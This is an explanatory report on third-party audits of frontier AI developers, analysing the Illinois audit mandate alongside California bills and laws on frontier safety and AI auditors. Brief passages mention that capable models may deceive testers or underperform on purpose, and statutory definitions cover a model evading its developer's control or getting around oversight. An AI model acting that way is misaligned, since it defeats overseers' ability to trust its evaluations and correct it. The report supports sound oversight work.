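# Mandatory third-party audits of frontier AI developers: what audit standards must specify and what poorly specified audits miss

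## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer?

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a systematic examination of the company by an outside party, who compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Frontier AI developers are the few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, outsiders have so far examined these firms mostly with the firms' consent. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law on July 6, 2026, requiring the largest of these firms to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in CPA Practice Advisor, called this the first time any American government had required an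 outside check on an AI company's safety claims.

In professional use, an audit has definite parts, and its value depends on how they are specified.

### Three parties and five parts

Accountants have described such examinations most precisely, and their description applies to AI with little change. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants worldwide, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers examinations of anything other than past accounts. Each examination involves three parties. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner, here the auditor, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people whose confidence depends on that conclusion, and for a frontier developer they could be regulators, customers, insurers, investors or the public.

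At least one user of an audit must be someone other than the responsible party, according to *The five elements* by the chartered accountants' body ICAEW. This user may work for the same company, for instance on a board that wants a check on its managers. An audit can therefore meet the professional definition even if nobody outside the company receives the results.

To illustrate the five parts, suppose a developer has published a rule for releasing new models. Before each release, its staff will test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, and a named executive will approve the release.

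The subject matter of an audit is whatever the auditor examines, such as the developer's release procedure, its overall security, or the model itself. ICAEW asks that the subject matter be identifiable and consistently measurable, which is much easier to achieve for a procedure than for the dangerousness of a model.

The criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the subject matter. For company accounts, they are financial reporting standards. In the invented case, they are the developer's own rule, though an auditor could also use a statute or industry best practice. According to ICAEW, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A rule that staff will test "as appropriate" would meet these requirements poorly, because two competent auditors could read it in opposite ways. Under an older edition of the accountants' common rulebook, the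 Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), an auditor in that position can either find better criteria or examine only the aspect of the subject matter for which the existing criteria are good enough, and make clear in the report that it leaves out the rest.

Evidence is the information on which the auditor bases the conclusion. The IAASB distinguishes its quantity from its quality. A thick file of signed approval forms, for example, is still weak evidence that the signers read the test results. Audits also differ in who measures the subject matter. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company, does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. An auditor of the weapon test could therefore check the developer's records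 of the test or run it again.

The level of assurance is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give. The IAASB recognises two levels. For reasonable assurance, auditors do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state an opinion directly, such as that the company followed its rule. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and report only whether they noticed anything that suggests the company's account is materially wrong. Accountants reserve the word "audit" for reasonable assurance on past accounts and call the limited kind a "review", but people who write about AI use the terms more loosely. For frontier AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, graded by how much the auditor takes on trust from the company.

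The auditor puts the conclusion in a written report. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence for either level of assurance, and a conclusion with reservations would not be adequate for the report's users, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion, or resign where the law allows it.

### Evaluation, verification, certification and inspection

Several other activities are also called audits. Most of the distinctions below follow Brundage and colleagues, a group of 48 authors from research institutes, universities and testing organisations who set out to give the field a common vocabulary.

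An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In August 2025, for example, the security company Irregular published an evaluation of the cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Such a result is not yet a judgement, because evaluators can establish that a model completes four in ten hacking exercises without anyone deciding whether that is too many.

Verification is narrower and means confirming whether one specific claim is true. For example, an outsider might check a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model. That figure can matter legally because the state laws apply only above a certain amount.

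An audit may draw on evaluations and verified claims, but it covers the company as well as the model. An auditor under the Illinois law might read the records of a release decision, interview the people who made it, and sign a report on whether the developer complied.

Certification formally confirms that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certificates usually last for a fixed term, which suits AI poorly because a developer may change its model within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse or be reviewed again as soon as the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

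In a government inspection, officials carry out the examination themselves, normally with legal power to enter premises and demand records. The closest thing in AI is the testing of some models before release by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testing itself is evaluation, but it resembles inspection in that the state employs the testers.

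Under the framework in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, a practitioner must not misuse the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" in a report on any other kind of work, in case readers trust it more than they should.

### Why outsiders want audits

Much of the evidence about a model's safety is confidential. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors work from public information and public products, which seldom show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When a developer does give assessors access to confidential material, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors may publish.

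Some of this secrecy is legitimate. A full description of a model's safeguards would help people who want to break them, and training methods are valuable to competitors. The same authors expect non-public evidence to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and partly because more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose. If they are right, publishing more will not be enough, and someone will have to examine the private material and report on it in a form others can use.

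In a recent case, METR, a research organisation that assesses AI capabilities and risks, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. It let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put the evidence together, and much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Members of the public could not have done much with the raw documents. They received METR's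 judgement and an account of how much of its basis stayed hidden.

The other reason for outside scrutiny is that developers otherwise judge themselves. The company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release also loses money and competitive position if it holds the model back. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. They add that a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts even when everyone acts in good faith. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) states that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and New York's legislators later adopted almost the same sentence. Both states responded by requiring disclosure.

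Developers have accepted part of the argument. When Anthropic presented its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it wrote, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." The company plans to have embedded evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the firm, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Brundage and colleagues report some evidence that outside scrutiny helps: the British and American institutes' tests before release identified safety issues that developers then dealt with. But those were technical tests of models by government specialists, so they support outside scrutiny in general more than they support audits of companies. The paper's hopes for audits also deserve a little caution, because several of its 48 authors work for organisations that would be natural candidates to do the auditing,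 including METR and the testing company UL Solutions. The conflict of interest inside the developers is clear without relying on the authors' views.

### The terms in the state laws

Illinois was the third state to pass a law of this type, and its definitions closely follow those of California and New York, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Four terms recur throughout.

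The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like the other two laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning or other substantial retraining. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory with little revenue of its own can qualify through its parent company.

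Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and it has begun to track capability less closely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026). A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, so the laws still cover Anthropic if any of its models exceeds it. But the statutory duties apply to frontier models, and a very capable model below the threshold is not one. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by defining frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad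 set of capability tests. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, whether the state's definitions need to change.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning than the phrase suggests. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

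- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legislators excluded risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The second item also would not seem to apply when a hacker steers a model through an attack step by step, because the hacker is supplying human oversight. The wording also leaves out harm that builds up over thousands of separate conversations, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because it never amounts to a single incident. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine such harm.

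A frontier AI framework is the developer's own documented set of protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. Illinois legislators, like those in the other two states, listed topics the framework must address, including the capability thresholds that signal danger, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, and the security of unreleased models. The company largely decides what to write on each topic.

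An auditor of such a company can check whether it has the documents, steps and sign-offs that a rule or its own framework requires (procedural compliance), or whether the model and its safeguards keep catastrophic risk low (substantive safety). The developer in the invented case could run its weapon test, file the results and get the executive's approval, and an auditor could truthfully confirm all of this even if the test could not detect the danger.

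## What does the Illinois audit mandate require?

Section 10(d) of the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Public Act 104-0538) requires each large frontier developer to retain a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The required audit therefore covers only Section 10, which deals with the developer's frontier AI framework and with what the company tells the public and the state about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to examine incident reporting (Section 15), registration with the state (Section 18) or whistleblower protection (Section 20).

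Some lawyers describe the audit more broadly than the statute does. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, describes it as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations", and another firm, Cooley, also refers to compliance with the Act as a whole. But the statute governs, and its wording does not require an audit of whether a developer met the 72-hour deadline for telling the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury.

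### The duties under audit

The central duty in Section 10 is to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
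4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) against tampering and theft;
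8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must comply with the framework it writes, so its commitments become criteria for the audit. The audit therefore covers a little of what its scope otherwise leaves out. For example, if a framework commits the company to reporting incidents to the state within a day, the auditor has to check that commitment, even though the statutory deadline is in Section 15.

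The audit is also somewhat wider than the check on the framework that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes. Under Section 10, a large developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

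Section 10's ban on misleading statements could be important, since it is probably the closest the audit comes to assessing whether a model is safe. A company may violate the ban if it announces that its model poses little risk while its own test results suggest otherwise, and an auditor who has read those results is well placed to notice.

### Start date and choice of auditor

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act as a whole takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Cooley gives 2028 as the effective date for the whole Act.

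The duty to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028. For a company that already qualifies, the duty under Illinois law to follow its framework therefore starts on the same day as the duty to be audited. An auditor who starts work that January will have almost no record of compliance to examine. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days between the two duties. The law sets neither the period an audit must cover nor a deadline for the auditor's report, so the first reports could arrive at different times. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit beforehand.

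The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, this requires the firm to have hired such experts before, but does not require one to work on the audit itself.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". An auditor who owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but it is less clear whether a firm that also sells the developer consulting or model testing would. The statute covers only financial interests, so the column in CPA Practice Advisor goes further than the text when it treats research relationships between evaluation laboratories and developers as the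 one arrangement the statute forbids.

### Access, report and publication

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The clause does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff, so an auditor who wants to do either would have to negotiate for it or argue that the general wording covers it.

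The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, such as making auditors read documents on its premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and requiring confidentiality. These precautions are reasonable for documents that a rival or a hostile state would want, but they make the audit harder to check afterward. The CPA Practice Advisor column lists documentation that another professional can reproduce as one mark of a mature assurance profession, and an auditor who isn't allowed to take notes can produce little of it.

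The auditor's report must contain seven things:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them the power to do so;
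- a list of the people involved in the audit;
- their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

Auditors have the most room for judgment when assessing internal controls, the company's own checks that its rules are followed. Even if every form was in order, an auditor could report that the head of safety had formal authority but could not in practice delay a release.

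Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a general summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

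The developer itself may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow. An auditor could check whether the redactions in the framework were necessary, since the rule on redactions is part of Section 10. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, so at best the following year's auditor could review those redactions.

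Officials who request the report also receive it with redactions, and Section 10 gives them no right to demand the full text. The legislators evidently expected that officials might still obtain unredacted reports and auditors' working papers, perhaps in an investigation, since they exempted both from the state's Freedom of Information Act. Developers have some reason to redact freely. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators".

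### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, and private citizens cannot sue for violations. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to have the audit done, publish or transmit a required document, report a critical safety incident or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or about 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

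An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, but the breaches it describes may be. The Act contains no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

### How the bill passed

Senate Bill 315 had been in the Illinois Senate for more than a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed a replacement for its entire text on May 11, 2026. LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that it had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House 110 to 0 on May 27.

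OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the bill (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). OpenAI presented the bill as part of an effort to create a national standard. Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, supported the audit requirement in particular. When Governor Pritzker signed the bill, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

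The opposition came mainly from technology trade groups. NYU Stern names NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive burden on firms with few or no lawyers. Startups below the $500 million revenue threshold do not need an audit, but Kudon argued that this would soon not be much money in the industry. He also complained that Illinois was departing from the framework that California and New York shared.

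The audit clause changed considerably during those weeks. In committee on May 13, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from acting as an auditor. He was right, because the version then under consideration, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, set no qualifications for auditors. Edly-Allen's second amendment, filed on May 19, contained the audit clause that was enacted, and her third and fourth did not change it. Curran later became a co-sponsor of the bill.

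| | Version of May 11 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest audit duty | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Rules for the audit | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Independence | The word "independent" only | No financial interest either way; no result-dependent pay |
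| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, subject to security protocols |
| Findings on compliance | Any identified noncompliance | Substantial compliance and material deviations |
| Copy for officials on request | Redactions only as federal law requires | Redactions on all the grounds open to the developer |

The changes on qualifications and independence made the audit stronger, while those on findings and redactions let a developer keep more from the state. Schweikert reports that the emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all asked for amendments, but does not specify who asked for which change.

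### What the text leaves open

"Generally accepted auditing standards" is the accounting term for the rules on auditing company accounts. Nobody has written equivalent rules for frontier AI safety, and the Act does not assign anyone to write them. It also creates no license for auditors and no body to discipline them. NYU Stern suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The Act does not state the level of assurance required, although its reference to auditing standards suggests the fuller, "reasonable" kind.

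The Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations", so two auditors could disagree about the same conduct and both sign reports that satisfy the Act. Suppose a framework promises eight tests before each release and the developer runs seven. One auditor might call this a minor lapse, while another might call it material because the missing test was the only one that dealt with biological weapons.

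The largest gap is that no clause requires the developer's approach to be good. The framework must only describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The fourth topic mentions the adequacy of mitigations, but the developer only has to describe how it reviews its own safeguards. Cooley writes that AI audits involve verifying whether mitigations work. Under Section 10(d), an auditor would have to verify this only if the developer's framework or another duty in Section 10 required it.

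Legislators could have drawn on a stricter, separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require a large developer to write a plan that, if successfully implemented, "would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk". The auditor would have to list every passage too unclear for anyone to tell whether the company had complied. NYU Stern gives an example from laboratories' published frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor cannot find a breach of that passage because the company has not committed to doing anything. The separate bill would also let the attorney general inspect the unredacted audit report.

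The audit's narrow scope looks odd beside Section 17 of the enacted law, which lets a developer comply with Illinois law by following a federal regime that the emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal regime must include independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Illinois's own audit does not cover incident reporting under Section 15, and it covers risk assessments only through the duties in Section 10. The drafters may have thought their audit clause covered more than it does. Or they may have meant to hold a federal substitute to a higher standard, but under the same sentence the federal requirements need only be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those of the Act. Either way, a federal law that does not require audits would not qualify.

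### The objection that no such profession exists

NetChoice (2026) made the most detailed case against the mandate in testimony to a House committee on May 26, the day before the final vote. Section 10(d) requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but NetChoice argued that no standard-setting body, regulator or industry group has produced any for frontier model safety, and that auditors have no recognized certification or agreed method. Developers would therefore face what NetChoice called "undefined audits against non-existent standards", and the state could penalize any company that found no auditor. NetChoice asked the committee to remove the audit clause, or at least delay it until a study had established whether the necessary institutions could exist.

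NetChoice also objects in its testimony that the audited duties are vague, but much of this criticism concerns terms that aren't in the bill. It asks whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would count as "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and how an auditor could measure a child's "severe emotional distress". Neither term is in the Act, and neither was in the bill before the committee, since the House passed the Senate's text without amendment. Both appear in the separate bill on public safety and child protection. Another phrase NetChoice disputes, "no meaningful human oversight", is in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. NetChoice is right that this phrase is loose, but it affects which risks a framework must address, and an auditor does not have to certify that a company's oversight is meaningful.

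The remaining argument, about auditors and standards, does concern the enacted text. The House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The CPA Practice Advisor column, however, concedes that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The column says that accounting firms know how to audit an organization but have not yet built frontier expertise into their methods, while evaluation laboratories have the expertise but test models instead of auditing compliance.

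The column answers objections like NetChoice's by arguing that professions form after someone demands them. Its examples are Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, the Chicago Board of Trade's grading of grain, and the auditing profession's growth after the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The writers, James and Chase Malackowski, co-founded AIQA Global, an AI assurance company that stands to gain if they are right.

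The history in the column also gives NetChoice some support. In that history, someone first finds a way to measure a new technology, and a profession then forms around the measurement. Illinois has asked for a profession of AI auditors while people still disagree about how to measure AI. In the column's account of the securities laws, Congress also decided who was qualified to audit, which the Illinois legislators did not do.

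NYU Stern has a better answer, which is that the audit is feasible because it is limited in scope. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its published commitments without an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Accountants already do comparable work on subjects other than company accounts. Developers and auditors also have almost eighteen months between the signing of the law and the first audit duty. These points refute the claim that compliance is impossible, at least where the framework is specific enough to check. They do less to address the concern that audit quality will be uneven, because no one is responsible for writing a standard in that time, so audit methods may still differ when developers choose their auditors in 2028.

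## What do California, New York and the European Union require instead?

As of December 2026, neither California nor New York requires an outsider to audit a frontier developer. Legislators in both states drafted annual audit requirements much like the one Illinois later adopted, but those requirements did not become law. California has since passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither obliges a developer to hire an auditor. The European Union relies on testing. Companies that sign its code of practice commit to having outsiders test their models, with exceptions, and EU officials can test a model themselves.

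These regimes also differ in whether the outsider would check procedural compliance or substantive safety.

### The audit California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains much of the wording of the Illinois audit clause. The bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. From January 1, 2026, their developers would have had to retain a third-party auditor each year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section".

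Illinois uses almost the same phrase, but its section contains different duties. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An auditor could hardly have confirmed compliance without judging how dangerous the model was.

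The bill also made the procedural duties easier to audit. A developer's safety protocol had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The company had to record its tests so that others could replicate them. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement that included an assessment of the risk that the protocol, even if followed, would not prevent critical harm. In the invented case of a weapon test that could not detect the danger, an auditor under SB 1047 would have had clear grounds to object even if the company had completed all the paperwork correctly.

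Such an audit would have been hard to carry out because there was no agreed measure of unreasonable risk. But the bill did require the state's Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The first audits could have come a year before the first rules. The bill also included civil penalties, which the Illinois law lacks, for auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly.

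Under SB 1047, the public would have received a redacted audit report, but the attorney general could have demanded the full one. The bill would have exempted the attorney general's copy from California's public records law, so the state could have seen a company's trade secrets without making them public. The Illinois audit section gives officials no right to the full report.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, quotes part of his veto message. Newsom objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He does not criticize the audit in the quoted passage. His objection also applies to the law he signed a year later, which again uses a computing threshold.

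### Disclosure without audits in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a framework on the same ten topics that Illinois later listed, and similar transparency reports. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, and each report must describe their involvement. A developer that used no outside assessors could comply by saying so.

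An earlier version of SB 53 also included an audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative staff analysis for a hearing on July 1, 2026. Each year, an auditor would have assessed whether a large developer complied with its own safety protocol, and the attorney general would have received the results. This audit was narrower than the one in SB 1047 because it would have measured the company only against its own commitments. Legislators dropped it before passing the bill.

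Without an audit, California depends on other ways of finding out that a company has ignored its framework. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, requires developers to report critical safety incidents and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. These measures help when an employee speaks up or something goes wrong, but they are less likely to reveal that a company skipped a test.

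The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found the same pattern across California's AI bills. Earlier versions of a law on companion chatbots and a bill on bias in health care also required independent audits, but later versions did not. By the date of the hearing, California had not enacted any law requiring an independent audit of an AI system.

The committee's staff looked for an explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups. Like NetChoice in Illinois, the groups objected that AI auditing lacked standards and accountable professionals, and they called the existing supply "virtually non-existent". The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. This is plausible, but the evidence is a letter from groups that had other reasons to dislike audits. They wrote it to oppose AB 1405,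 a bill to regulate AI auditors and so one remedy for the problem they described.

### How SB 813 lost its safety standards

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 had changed its approach several times before then, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the successive versions. In an early version, the attorney general would have authorized private organizations to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

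By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two kinds of standard for AI auditors:

- a minimum compliance standard, for judging whether a system met the requirements of California law;
- an advanced safety standard, for judging whether it substantially exceeded them, including whether its level of risk was appropriate given its uses and the likelihood and severity of harm.

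For a frontier developer, the minimum standard would have covered largely procedural compliance, because that is most of what SB 53 requires. The advanced standard would have covered substantive safety, and specially designated auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have applied it. Both standards were voluntary for developers, but an auditor's report would have shown which one a company had met.

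The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. This objection has some force, since the commission would have had to cover medicine and banking as well as frontier models. It applies less to a standard for frontier developers alone, but the bill did not offer one separately. TechNet argued that a Californian definition of "substantially exceeds compliance" would add to a patchwork of state rules.

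On July 1 the committee proposed rewriting the minimum standard in terms of a system's "operational effectiveness" and the "design and implementation of internal controls", but later amendments removed both standards and the commission. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them, and when to suspend or remove them.

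The agency must "identify and consider existing standards" when it sets these criteria, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The agency does not have to write an audit standard, so California will vouch for an auditor's expertise without having decided what a good audit consists of.

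The law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". In the invented case, an auditor could check that the release software blocks a launch until the executive approves it, and that nobody has bypassed the block. This check is useful, but it would not show whether the executive was right to approve the launch.

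This definition is oddly mismatched with that of an IVO, which is an auditor with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". The state will select IVOs for their ability to judge risk, but the only audit its law defines is an examination of controls. The two definitions probably reflect different stages of the bill. A developer can still hire an IVO to assess a model's risks.

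SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model in California. An IVO also does not have to carry out compliance audits to gain its status. The main legal incentive for an audit is weak. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The presumption in the early version of SB 813 would have helped developers much more.

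The Illinois audit duty begins on the day California's designation rules are due. A developer could hire a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit, and the designation would be some evidence of competence. But the agency will need time to assess applications after it publishes its rules, so unless it finishes the rules early, developers may choose their first Illinois auditors before any IVO exists.

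### What AB 1405 asks of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, uses the same definition of a covered AI audit and regulates the auditors. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit.

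The definition matters because California requires no audit of frontier developers. The 2025 version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed covered only audits required by state statute, so the bill would have regulated nothing until legislators required an audit. The final definition doesn't have that condition, so if a developer voluntarily hires an outside firm in 2029 to check the controls it uses to comply with SB 53, that firm will need to register.

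A registered auditor must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This wording allows for gaps in the standards more openly than the Illinois reference to generally accepted standards, and an auditor of frontier models may have few to follow. Licensed accountants can meet the law's requirements on reports and independence by following their profession's rules, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Those standards are well developed but were not written for frontier AI.

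The auditor's report must cover:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company implemented and followed those of its internal safety standards and protocols that are within the scope of the audit;
- the limitations of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
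- a signed statement that the audit followed the law.

The item on limitations improves on the Illinois list, because an Illinois auditor does not have to say what was missing. Under AB 1405, an auditor who asked for the records of a weapons test and did not receive them would have to report that gap if it was material. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and no provision requires anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

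AB 1405's independence rules go further than those in Illinois, which cover only financial ties. AB 1405 also bars business, employment and other relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety tests could not later audit those tests. Former employees of the developer who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team.

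Legislators weakened other protections as the bill advanced. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Legislators also removed a general duty of confidentiality, which the trade groups had asked for. Accountants still have their own professional confidentiality rules, but developers will probably need contracts to bind everyone else.

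AB 1405's effect on Illinois audits of Californian companies is unclear. Under one clause, the law does not affect an audit required by another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". If that phrase refers to the 2029 registration deadline, the law would not affect the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. Her reading is fair, since a state that wants to require audits will first need to know who is qualified to do them. But she is also predicting what legislators will do, and California's legislators have so far removed audit requirements more often than they have passed them.

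### New York's dropped audit

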